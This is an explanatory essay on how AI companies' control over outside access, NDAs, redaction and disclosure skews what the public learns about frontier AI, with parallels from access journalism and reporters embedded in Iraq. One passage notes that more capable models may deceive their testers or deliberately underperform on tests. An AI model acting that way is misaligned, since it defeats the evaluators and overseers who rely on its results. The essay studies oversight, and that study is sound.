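# How access to AI companies shapes what the public learns about frontier AI

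## What AI companies control and who depends on it

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. People in the field call these companies labs and the best current models frontier AI, whether or not the public can use them yet. Everyone else learns about frontier AI by using the released products, reading what the labs publish, and listening to people the labs have let inside. A lab that lets people inside decides who may come, when they may come, what they may see, and who may cut material from their work before it is published.

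Anyone with an account can ask a newly released chatbot two hundred medical questions and count the wrong answers, or try to get it to explain how to make a weapon, and then post the transcripts for other people to check. But questioning the chatbot will not reveal what the lab keeps internally, which may include a stronger version that only employees use, logs of what went wrong in training, a report on an internal incident, messages from staff who thought the release was premature, and an unpublished test that went badly.

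Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent inspection of AI labs, that readers of public documents usually cannot tell under what conditions a lab ran a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. They expect this gap in public knowledge to widen. Labs may keep their most dangerous systems in house or sell them only to chosen customers, and they already withhold details that criminals could use. More capable models may also deceive their testers or deliberately do badly on tests, which would make their answers alone less informative.

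AI companies control much of the evidence about their own work. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question that a customer with only a chat window could not have investigated. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR examined performance data for released and unreleased Anthropic models, figures on computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, though the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis.

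### Who needs to get in

Reporters want interviews, documents and early notice of releases from AI companies. In return, the companies get publicity and a chance to give readers their own account. Documentary filmmakers and authors need more access, because a film needs scenes and a book may require months of watching people at work. A company that grants this access can hope the film or book will reach people who never read technology news.

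Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the lab that test its models or review its safety claims. Besides METR, they include Apollo Research, which looks mainly for deceptive behaviour in models, and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks. Brundage and colleagues guess that the field has a few hundred full-time staff, including government testers. Evaluators want access that customers cannot buy, such as a model some weeks before its release, a version without the usual safeguards, the raw reasoning a model writes before it answers, or the records of how the lab trained it. In return, experts look for faults in the lab's work, sometimes for free. Brundage and colleagues add that a good outside review can reassure business and government customers, help win contracts, and serve as evidence in court that the company took reasonable care.

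Some evaluators, usually called embedded evaluators, now work from the lab's offices and have nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic began such an arrangement with METR in October 2026, giving six METR employees access to its internal AI tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Academics often just want a model that stays the same long enough to study. Outsiders who use the same API as ordinary customers provide the lab with research it did not have to pay for, but they face tight limits on the number of questions, updates that spoil unfinished experiments, and, at busy times, weaker versions that the provider swaps in without notice.

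Government testers, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine whether models threaten national security or public safety. They have found problems that labs then fixed before release, which benefits both the labs and the public. But governments seldom publish much about these tests (the UK institute publishes more than most), so the public may not learn much from them even if they make it safer.

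### Access that the subject can take back

Access here means permission to see people, places, models, data or documents that a lab could keep closed. Access dependence means needing this permission from the company one's work is about, which can refuse or withdraw it. A car reviewer can buy a car even if the manufacturer dislikes them, but an evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model has to ask the company that built it, and ask again for the next model. When reporters are dependent in this way, the result is called access journalism, which is reporting that relies on the continued cooperation of the people it covers. For example, a correspondent may get the first interview at every product launch and want to keep getting it.

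Almost nobody outside an AI company has a right to access what it controls. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described outside access to frontier systems as "dependent on developer discretion". Most evaluators had only the access ordinary users had. The rest worked under private contracts, usually for a few weeks at most and sometimes for days.

Outsiders have since gained more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is based on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In November, after Anthropic's October arrangement, OpenAI made its own with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In each case, the company chose to grant access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a mostly friendly commentary, observes that no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything, and that its programme falls short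 of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Europe is a partial exception. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to seeking independent evaluation, but signing is voluntary, and Meta had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote their paper.

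### The vocabulary of the bargain

AI labs that give outsiders access usually ask them to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal specified information. An evaluator who signs one may learn how much computing power went into a model but never be allowed to publish the figure.

The two sides also agree on the scope of the outside review, meaning the questions, dates, systems and records it may cover. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrow six-week, on-site review of the tests that OpenAI itself uses to catch behaviour such as deception in its models. An alarming problem in, say, the company's computer security would fall outside that scope, so if Transluce's findings didn't mention one, readers could not conclude that none existed.

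Access often comes with conditions on when people can publish. An embargo is an agreement to receive information early and publish nothing before a set time. For example, a reporter gets a briefing on a new model on Monday and holds the story until the launch on Thursday. Evaluators face a similar condition. In September 2026, OpenAI asked assessors to give it time to fix what they find before they publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

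Pre-publication review is the right of a text's subject or sponsor to read it before it appears, and sometimes to cut or block it. A company that opens its offices to an author might ask to see the chapters first. Redaction is the removal of particular information from a text before publication, like a blacked-out name in a court file. Redactions vary widely in how much they matter. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns a risk report by Anthropic, mentions five passages that the public version lacks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an eleven-week study, opens by disclosing much heavier redaction, in which Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and tell readers that material had been cut.

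Editorial control is power over the conclusions, wording or emphasis of someone else's text, which goes beyond redacting secrets. The two can sometimes be hard to tell apart. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding reflects badly on the company. Apollo may publish what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that. So if a worried engineer told Apollo something, the public could learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement, and not what the engineer said.

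The labs write the most widely read documents themselves. A system card is a document that a lab publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and risks. A typical one might report how often the model refused dangerous requests. Brundage and colleagues compare system cards to a company's financial statements, which outside accountants check. System cards currently fall short of that standard, since many mention outside testers only vaguely, and Google DeepMind, for one, tends not to name them.

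### Three ways a record can mislead

A lab could publish a false claim, such as that no tester had broken a model's safeguards when one had, and outsiders cannot rule this out. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much confidence they justify. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

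Slanted wording is subtler. In a well-documented example from August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had markedly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. METR also had the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the central estimate there was a speed-up factor just below two. Anthropic's staff thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was true, and Anthropic's doubts about its own estimate count in its favour, but the wording would still have misled readers about how close the estimate was to two.

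Uneven selection of what gets examined can mislead readers even when a report is accurate and unslanted. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness" in AI. For example, an auditor might examine a lab's flagship product and accurately report that it is well controlled, while an internal tool with wider permissions goes unexamined. Readers are misled when they assume the finding applies to the whole company. This can happen without anyone intending it, because auditors drift towards whatever is easiest to inspect.

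This is called selection bias, a distortion that arises when the way cases are chosen is related to what they show. A survey of gym members, for example, will make a town look fitter than it is. In AI, the selection starts with which companies outsiders get to test. As of January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had standing relationships with outside evaluators, Meta, Mistral and xAI worked with them less consistently, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside test of a Chinese system before its release. If labs that expect bad results are also slower to invite testers, the published results will make the industry look safer than it is, even if each one is honestly reported.

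Uneven selection can occur within a single review. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, set the scope, and in some cases may have been able to veto negative results. A fact-checker can catch a false statement, or find slanted wording by comparing it with the underlying figures, but could verify every line without detecting uneven selection, so it is the main concern in what follows.

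### What people disagree about

Some critics argue that depending on AI companies for access discourages evaluators from publishing adverse findings. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, partly on the ground that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. Brundage and colleagues more cautiously suggest that evaluators who need access to the next model may feel an unspoken pressure to avoid findings that would put that access at risk. They argue from incentives and do not count softened findings. However, in November 2026, weeks after moving into Anthropic's offices, METR publicly disagreed with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early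 warning threshold. This one disagreement cannot show that METR held nothing back, but it does show that an evaluator can depend on a company and still criticize it publicly. If the critics are right, people who can lose their access should publish fewer adverse findings than equally well-informed people who cannot.

Others hold that access is the only way to learn about hidden risks, and that its terms are worth accepting. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues the first point. Evaluators used to test the finished model shortly before release, but a model can do harm inside the company long before then. Much also depends on the company's own monitoring, which testing the model alone can't reveal. Apollo argues that testing just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, a 2026 security breach at a company that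 hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the lab restricts evaluators because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds the strain on a lab's staff and the risk of leaks, which it considers unlikely. But the lab itself decides what to restrict. Anthropic said its cuts to METR's November assessment protected information that could speed up rival developers. That may well be true, but readers have to rely on METR's description of evidence they cannot see. If those who think access is worth these restrictions are right, most adverse findings about what goes on inside the labs should come from people who accepted them.

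The third view is that dependence matters less than expertise, money and news habits. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' skill and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Outside testers also have a fraction of the labs' staff and computing power, and a reporter without technical training may miss the important line in a document that is already public. Money can bias judgement even where access is not a problem. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting to the same client. Friendship can also bias judgement, and METR has disclosed, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Newsrooms, on this view, would favour product launches over slow-moving risks even if every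 lab gave reporters full access to its files. The strong version of this view holds that if evaluators and reporters gained a permanent legal right of entry and nothing else changed, the public would learn about much the same risks as it does now. Solaiman's remark does not go that far, and is compatible with caring a great deal about access.

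## How accurate reports can add up to a false picture

Uneven selection can greatly shift the public record even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a lab has 1,000 internal matters that an outsider might write about. Of these, 400 would produce adverse findings, meaning results that reflect badly on the company, and the other 600 would produce reassuring ones. The true adverse share, p, is 0.4, and the odds of an adverse finding, p/(1 − p), are 2 to 3.

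To publish a finding, an outsider has to get past two gates. The lab must grant access to the matter, and someone must then clear the result for publication. Let a₁ be the chance that the lab grants access to an adverse matter, and a₀ the chance that it does so for a reassuring one. Let c₁ and c₀ be the chances that an adverse and a reassuring finding then get clearance. It follows that

published odds of an adverse finding = true odds × (a₁ × c₁) / (a₀ × c₀)

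which is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, written in odds. Suppose that a₁ = 0.3, a₀ = 0.8, c₁ = 0.7 and c₀ = 1. These rates are illustrations, not estimates for any real company.

| Illustrative counts | Adverse | Reassuring | Adverse share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All matters inside the lab | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Matters the lab opens to outsiders | 120 | 480 | 20% |
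| Findings that reach the public | 84 | 480 | about 15% |

All 564 published reports are accurate, but someone who reads them all will think that about one matter in seven is troubling, when in fact two in five are.

In this example, uneven access distorts the published share more than uneven clearance does. If the lab cleared everything but kept its uneven access, the published share would be 20%. If it evened out access but kept its uneven clearance, the share would be about 32%. Refused access is also harder for readers to spot. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had cut passages from METR's assessment, but when a lab refuses access, there is no report in which to disclose the refusal.

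The slant depends on the ratio between the rates, not on how high they are. A lab that rejected 90% of requests at random would leave the adverse share at 40%, while a lab with the rates in the table would approve far more requests but reduce the share to 15%. The number of outsiders a lab admits therefore does not show how slanted the resulting picture is. Collecting ten times as many reports, chosen the same way, would not correct the slant and would make readers more confident in the wrong number.

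A reader who knew the ratio could undo the distortion by dividing the published odds by it. Without the ratio, the reader can't tell whether a published share of 15% means a true share of 15% (if the ratio is 1), about 26% (if it is 0.5), about 64% (if it is 0.1), or something else. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), a theoretical paper about people who choose which of their experiments to reveal, calls a reader's belief "naive" if it assumes that they disclosed everything. In the lab example, that means assuming a ratio of 1.

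### When bad news is good advertising

The ratio can also exceed 1. A finding that a model can do something dangerous is a finding that the model is powerful, and a lab may be happy for people to hear that. If the lab opens 60% of such matters and only 40% of the dull, reassuring ones, and clears everything, the ratio is 1.5. Odds of 2 to 3 become odds of 1 to 1, and a true 40% appears as 50%. (These rates are illustrations too.)

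*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes a case that shows why people suspect this. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders patch their systems. Sam Altman later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". The warning could have been both wholly accurate and good publicity.

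But in Ding's own mathematical model, leading labs have a reason to keep quiet. If a lab with verifiable evidence that a capability is dangerous warns the public, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival lab may infer that the sender is ahead and speed up its own research. The labs with the most valuable lead lose the most from this, so they warn less often. In Ding's numerical illustration, 70% of the labs with a dangerous finding are technically advanced. About 28% of the less advanced labs issue a warning, against 18% of the advanced ones, so advanced labs send only 60% of the warnings. In the selection formula, the odds that a lab is advanced fall from 7 to 3 among labs with a dangerous finding to 3 to 2 among those that issue a warning.

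A dangerous finding may therefore help a lab with customers and investors while hurting it with competitors. Theory alone does not show which effect is larger, so it does not justify assuming that every adverse finding is under-reported.

### The reporter's side of the exchange

In addition to the lab's filtering, reporters may filter their own work, because they can lose future access if they publish a critical story. An interviewee told the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, "You sometimes have to trade off a present good for a future good."

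Economists treat this as a repeated exchange. Suppose a reporter who covers one lab learns something embarrassing about it. Let g be what the reporter gains by publishing now instead of holding the story, including extra readers, professional standing and the satisfaction of doing the job. Let v be the value of continued access in each later month. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the reporter gives to next month compared with this one. δ is low for a reporter about to change jobs and high for one who has built a career on covering this lab.

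If the lab responds by cutting the reporter off for good, the reporter loses access worth v next month, which counts as δv today, then δ²v for the month after, and so on forever. The sum is δv/(1 − δ), so the reporter publishes when

g > δv / (1 − δ)

If g = 3 and v = 1, the tipping point is δ = 0.75. At δ = 0.8, the lost access is worth 0.8/0.2 = 4, which is more than 3, so the reporter holds the story back. At δ = 0.7, it is worth 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so the reporter publishes. Two equally honest reporters with the same story could therefore make opposite choices because one is slightly more invested in the beat.

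The condition makes the strong assumption that retaliation is certain and permanent. If the patient reporter thinks there is only an even chance of being cut off, the expected loss falls from 4 to 2 and the reporter publishes the story. But a reporter who puts the chance of retaliation above three in four will hold the story back, even if the lab has made no threat and would not have minded.

The condition also implies that minor criticism disappears first. With δ = 0.8 and v = 1, the reporter will publish a scandal worth 10 but not a lapse worth 2. Readers would then see friendly coverage and an occasional scandal, with little of the minor criticism that might have warned them.

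The value of access, v, depends on the reporter's other sources. If former employees can supply stories worth half as much as the lab's own, v falls to 0.5 a month. At δ = 0.8 the total loss drops to 2, and the patient reporter now publishes. Shared blacklisting would raise v. If a second lab, also worth 1 a month, shut out anyone the first had cut off, v would double to 2. Even the reporter with δ = 0.7 would then face a loss of about 4.7 and stay quiet. This second lab is hypothetical, and the example is not evidence that AI companies coordinate in this way.

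Competition lowers v when it gives each reporter more sources, but it can raise v when it gives each source more reporters. *News Sources and Media Bias* (Garcia-Pires, Kind and Sørgard, 2012) models a source that offers a newspaper a scoop on the condition that the paper leaves out part of the story. The paper could print everything and sell more copies that day, but the source would then stop supplying it. The source has to let the paper print enough to make the bargain worth keeping, and if that is more than the source is willing to disclose, it offers nothing.

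When a second newspaper enters the market, the first has more to lose by going without the scoop, since its rival may print it and take its readers. The source can use this to demand that the paper leave more out. But Garcia-Pires and colleagues find that in other cases the source hands over information only because the papers compete. *The effects of strategic news sources on media coverage* (2017) keeps their finding that competition can worsen the problem. The 2012 paper also cites an empirical study of financial journalism by Dyck and Zingales, who found that reporters slanted stories more in their sources' favor when no alternative source existed.

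*Information Gatekeeping, Access Control and Media Bias* (Eraslan and Özertürk, 2016), a preliminary draft about politicians and the press, explains how a reporter who goes easy on the powerful could keep an audience. In its model, a politician wants a journalist whom the public thinks honest, because only then does favourable coverage win votes, but whom the politician privately knows to be pliable. An ambitious journalist can maintain both reputations as long as the public can learn little from other sources. The journalist in the model misreports bad news, which goes further than omitting it, but the condition about outside information carries over fairly naturally to a lab whose inner workings nobody else can see.

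### When silence counts as bad news

Readers can also notice what is missing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and the seller cannot lie on the label. A seller with three apples could truthfully write "at least three", so buyers conclude that a box with no label is empty. "At least six" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller does best by stating the true number.

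The same logic applies to labs. Suppose three labs have run a safety test and scored 90, 60 and 30, and everyone knows all three ran it. If they all stay silent, a reader will guess the average, 60, for each, so the lab with 90 gains by publishing. The reader's guess for the other two then falls to 45, so the lab with 60 publishes as well, and the lab still silent must have scored 30. Economists call this unravelling.

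Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misstate them. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only some of the facts. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. So if a lab ran ten tests and published only the best three results, readers should assume the other seven were no better than the worst of those three.

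Full unravelling in AI would make access terms almost irrelevant, because the public could read any refusal as an admission, but it depends on strong assumptions. Anyone must be able to verify a disclosure, disclosing must have no downside for the company, and the audience must know that the company has the information. Readers must also assume the worst when a company is silent. If they assume that a silent lab is average, the lab with 30 does very well by saying nothing.

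*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops the assumption that the audience knows what information the company has. A manager may or may not have the information, and one who lacks it cannot prove that. Managers then disclose only evidence above some threshold, as *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) summarizes the result. Those with worse evidence stay silent, and the audience cannot tell them from managers who have none.

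Suppose 100 labs could run a certain safety test, 40% of them would fail it, and only half have run it. Of the 50 that ran it, 30 passed and reported their results, while 20 failed and reported nothing. Of the 70 silent labs, 50 have no result to report, so the chance that a silent lab is untested is 50/70, or about 71%. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter's *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology* gives the general formula, q/(q + (1 − q)s), where q is the chance that a company has no information and s is the chance that a company with information withholds it. Here q is 0.5 and s is 0.4.

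Of the 70 silent labs, 20 failed the test and another 20 are untested but would fail, which together make about 57%. Silence therefore raises a reader's estimate of the chance that a lab has failed or would fail from 40% to 57%. Publishing a failure would raise it to 100%, so the labs that failed keep quiet. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter also explain why neither full disclosure nor full silence lasts. If readers believed that every lab with a result published it, they would take silence to mean "untested", and labs that failed would stay silent to avoid suspicion. If readers believed that no lab published, the labs that passed would publish.

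How much readers can infer from silence therefore depends on how sure they are that a result exists. If 90 of the 100 labs had run the test, 87% of the silent ones would have failed it or would have failed if they had run it. If all 100 had run it, the figure would be 100%. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a range of ways to publicize an outside review, from a detailed report to no public sign that the review took place. It also describes an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings but still requires disclosure of the review's purpose and dates. Even this seemingly weak clause would let readers know that a review took place, so they could start to count the missing findings against the company.

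They would not count as proof, because a company can have legitimate reasons for silence. Grossman warned that voluntary disclosure breaks down when disclosing is costly, and urged "extreme caution" about drawing policy conclusions from the costless case. Dye's title refers to information whose release would not affect a firm's future earnings, which is the simpler case. Much of what a lab knows about its models would help its rivals, as Anthropic argued when it defended its cuts to METR's assessment. If a lab would withhold good and bad results alike for this reason, its silence is weak evidence of either.

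### What selected evidence can still teach

Even when a company publishes data, readers can usually check that the data are real more easily than that they are complete. Gao studies what happens when a company holds a large dataset and the audience does not know how large. Suppose a big lab runs 900 trials of a safeguard, which fails in 360 of them, or 40%. The lab publishes all 540 successes but only 60 of the failures, so the public sees 600 trials with a 10% failure rate. A smaller lab that runs 600 trials, has 60 failures and publishes every result would release an identical table.

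A sceptical reader has to give both tables less weight. The honest lab is believed less because the other might have left out results, and the lab with more data to discard has an advantage. Gao finds that this advantage shrinks towards zero as the audience becomes surer how much data each side started with. So publishing a count of all the trials a lab ran, including those it left out, would help readers considerably even if the lab never released the missing results.

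Selected evidence can still be useful. *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares how much a decision maker learns from the best results in a larger batch with how much they learn from the same number of results picked at random. The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* (2021) likens this to an examiner who either sets questions at random or lets the candidate choose favourites from a longer list. Di Tillio and colleagues show that the answer depends on the shape of the random variation in the results, and specifically on the reverse hazard rate, which is a distribution's density at a given value divided by the probability of falling at or below that value. Selection always helps the decision maker for one class of distributions and always hurts for another.

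Publishing only the best score can help readers when scores follow a bell curve. Suppose a model's score on a test varies around its true ability with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the lab runs the test ten times and publishes the best score, that score will be about 15 points too high on average, but its standard deviation will be only about 6. A reader who knows it is the best of ten can subtract 15 and get a better estimate than one random score would have given, but a reader who takes it for a typical run will overrate the model by about 15 points.

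A genuine pass-or-fail demonstration can tell the audience almost nothing about how reliable a model is if the lab chooses which attempt to show. For example, one hypothetical model might refuse a dangerous request half the time and another nine times in ten. A single random attempt would give a reader some idea of which model is which. But if a lab makes ten attempts and shows a visiting film crew one refusal, either model would almost certainly have produced one to show, since even the weaker model would fail all ten only about once in a thousand times.

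### Predictions, and the numbers nobody has

The models predict that the public will hear too little about problems that embarrass a lab without making it look powerful, and perhaps too much about problems that do make it look powerful. They predict the most self-censorship when a reporter depends on one company, expects to cover it for years, and has a moderately important story. They also predict that the public will learn more from silence when it can tell that a test took place, and that outside information can lead labs to disclose more as well as fill gaps. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023), which models company managers and investors, finds that public information can increase voluntary disclosure.

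The size of each of these effects is unknown for AI. Nobody has published estimates of a₁, a₀, c₁ or c₀ for any lab. Doing so would require a list of the requests the lab refused and the findings it cut, sorted by whether they were adverse, and any such lists are private. Nobody has measured g, v or δ for reporters who cover AI, or how often a lab that says nothing about a test has run it. Researchers have, however, measured suppression in drug trials.

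The closest figures for AI measure what companies have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' commitments to share their evaluation results between 0% and 77%, with Anthropic at the top, OpenAI and Microsoft at 64%, and Google DeepMind at 43%. A company could score high and still give some outsiders more access than others, or score low and share the little it does evenly.

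Studying published reports more closely will not fill the gap. In Ding's numerical example, letting labs report dangers confidentially as well as publicly cuts the chance that a public warning leads a rival to accelerate from 61% to 8%. The share of public warnings that come from advanced labs stays at exactly 60%, so a researcher who looked only at which labs issued warnings would conclude that nothing had changed. Ding proposes requiring labs to keep confidential logs of all their evaluations and file them with an oversight body or a third-party evaluator, who could then compare what the labs found with what they announced.

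## Reporters and the risk of being cut off

In August 2019, OpenAI let Karen Hao, then a reporter at MIT Technology Review, into its San Francisco offices for three days. Hao's profile, published in February 2020, described a company whose secrecy and need for money no longer matched its public ideals. OpenAI then refused to speak to Hao for three years.

Reporters request access through the company's press office, which gets more requests than it can grant and rarely explains a refusal. A reporter who is turned down usually cannot tell whether the company had no time or holds a grudge.

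If the company agrees to an interview, it sets conditions. "On the record" means that the reporter may quote and name the speaker. "On background" usually means that the reporter may use the information but must credit it to a vaguer source, such as "a person familiar with the company's plans". Under quote approval, a source talks freely on background and decides afterwards which sentences the reporter may attribute by name, so the source can replace a candid remark with a dull one. In 2012 The New York Times told its reporters to refuse this arrangement. In 2021 the technology site The Verge announced that it would push back against company spokespeople who expected to speak on background by default. A press officer may also sit in on the interview, and a junior researcher with doubts about a launch is unlikely to voice them in front of a colleague who reports to management.

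On a visit, a reporter sees only what the company chooses to show. OpenAI kept parts of its offices closed to Hao. But Hao spoke to nearly three dozen people in all, including former employees, collaborators and outside experts, and so did not depend only on the people OpenAI had put forward.

After a story runs, a company may give the reporter another interview if it liked the coverage, or stop replying if it didn't. By Hao's later account, Sam Altman told staff in an email that the profile was bad but not catastrophic. He conceded that it had found a real gap between OpenAI's image and its reality, and proposed adjusting the company's messaging in response.

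Hao's case shows that a lab will sometimes cut off a critic, but not how often this happens or whether other reporters softened their coverage after seeing it. Softer coverage would matter more to the public than the cutoff itself, since Hao's story was at least published.

### News that follows the officials

Reporters can end up with a narrow picture even if nobody threatens them. The best-known account of this is *Toward a Theory of Press–State Relations in the United States* (1990) by the political scientist W. Lance Bennett. Bennett argued that journalists "index" the range of views in the news to the range that officials are voicing. If the two main parties disagree about a war, the news covers the debate, but if both support it, an article that balances comments from the two parties will include no opponent of the war.

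Bennett's main case was The New York Times's coverage of American funding for the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. The paper included fewer critical voices when opposition in Congress weakened, although polls showed that much of the public still opposed the funding.

The same habit could shape reporting on AI. A reporter who calls the leading labs will hear real disagreement about how fast to build and how to test, and could report every side of it fairly. But that reporter might never hear from people who think nobody should build such systems, or from the contract workers who label the training data.

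Indexing and access dependence call for different remedies. Guaranteed access would change the coverage of a reporter who fears being cut off, but a reporter who indexes would keep calling the same people. Studies of the press rarely separate the two, but the 2003 invasion of Iraq came close to a test because reporters covered the same war under different terms of access.

### Embedded reporters in Iraq

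The US military embedded about 600 journalists in its units for the invasion of Iraq. They ate, slept and travelled with the soldiers they covered, and could not switch to another unit. According to *Controlling the Media in Iraq*, an article by the sociologist Andrew Lindner in the magazine Contexts, they also signed a contract that let officers review their reports before release, required a military escort, and allowed the government to dismiss them at any time for any reason.

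Critics expected two kinds of distortion. Reporters might come to like the soldiers who were keeping them alive, and so write about them in a warmer tone. Or they might write honestly but see only what the unit saw, which would affect their choice of subjects.

In *Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units* (2004), Pfau, Haigh and colleagues tested mainly for tone. They analysed 291 articles from four large American newspapers, covering the first five days of the 1991 Gulf War, the 2001 war in Afghanistan and the 2003 ground operations in Iraq. On a seven-point scale of favourability towards the military, embedded reporters' articles averaged 4.27 and other reporters' articles 3.42. If 4 is neutral, the embedded reporters' articles were slightly favourable on average and the others slightly critical.

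The gap was wider on a five-point scale of how "episodic" an article was, meaning how much it focused on particular people and events instead of explaining the wider situation. Articles by embedded reporters averaged 4.56, and those by other reporters averaged 2.82. Embedding made a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations in framing and about 1 in tone.

The study has weaknesses. Department of Defense public affairs staff scored the articles while taking a university course. They agreed with each other at least 87% of the time, but colleagues can share a bias. The group of non-embedded articles is also so large that it must include many from the two earlier wars, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the wars. And coverage of the 2003 invasion as a whole was no more favourable than coverage of the earlier wars, although embedded reporters wrote much of it.

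*Embedding the Truth* (2005), by Sean Aday, Steven Livingston and Maeve Hebert, found a weaker result on tone in television coverage. It analysed 1,820 stories on five American networks and the Arab channel Al Jazeera. As Lindner summarizes its figures, 9% of embedded reporters took a supportive tone, against 5.6% of reporters working independently, and embedded reporters were among the most neutral groups in the study. But the study also found that the American networks mostly showed weapons and battles, with little blood or dissent. Almost every story could be neutral while the coverage as a whole was lopsided, which is the problem the selection formula describes.

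Lindner measured this more directly. He and two assistants collected up to five articles by each English-language print reporter in Iraq during the first six weeks of the war, for a total of 742 articles by 156 journalists. He compared embedded reporters with those stationed in Baghdad and those who travelled independently, often with a hired car and guards. For each article, he recorded whether it covered topics such as combat, soldiers' deaths, bombing and civilian deaths, and whether it used soldiers or Iraqi civilians as sources.

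About half of embedded reporters' articles dealt with combat or military movements, and only 37% included a human-interest story about a soldier. But 93% used a soldier as a source, more than twice the rate among independent reporters. Only 12% mentioned civilian deaths, compared with 30% of independent reporters' articles and half of those by Baghdad-based reporters. At least 2,100 Iraqi civilians died in those six weeks.

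Embedded reporters also dominated the coverage that most people saw. They made up 64% of the print journalists in Iraq and wrote 71% of the 186 front-page articles in the sample. If front-page articles mentioned civilian deaths at the same rates as the rest, roughly 17% to 23% of them would have done so, well below the rate for either of the other groups of reporters.

The reporters in Baghdad, like the embedded ones, worked under restrictions. Until Saddam Hussein's government fell, many of them attended its briefings and toured the city with its official escorts. They covered the bombing well and the soldiers less well. Lindner judged their view about as narrow as that of the embedded reporters, but from the civilian side. Independent reporters produced the most varied coverage. They interviewed Iraqis in nearly three quarters of their articles and covered combat and troop movements almost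 as often as embedded reporters did.

Nobody assigned these reporters to their groups at random. Independent travel was expensive, so mostly large national newspapers and wire services paid for it, and they may have wanted different stories anyway. An editor with one reporter among the troops and another in Baghdad would also have expected different stories from them. Readers who commented on Lindner's article, including a soldier who had served three tours, said that many reporters embedded for their own safety and that American audiences wanted to read about American troops. Lindner largely agreed. These points weaken the claim that the contract itself narrowed the coverage, but a reporter who cannot leave a unit will have trouble interviewing people the unit does not meet, whatever the editor wants.

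Readers of articles about AI labs should ask which people the reporter could not have met. An article's sceptical tone does little to answer that, because an article can be blunt about overwork, rivalry and technical failure inside a lab and still leave out everyone outside the lab who is affected by it.

### The Pentagon's press badges

Embedded reporters in Iraq had a narrow view, but the Pentagon still wanted them there. In October 2025, it set conditions for access to its headquarters that almost no reporters would accept.

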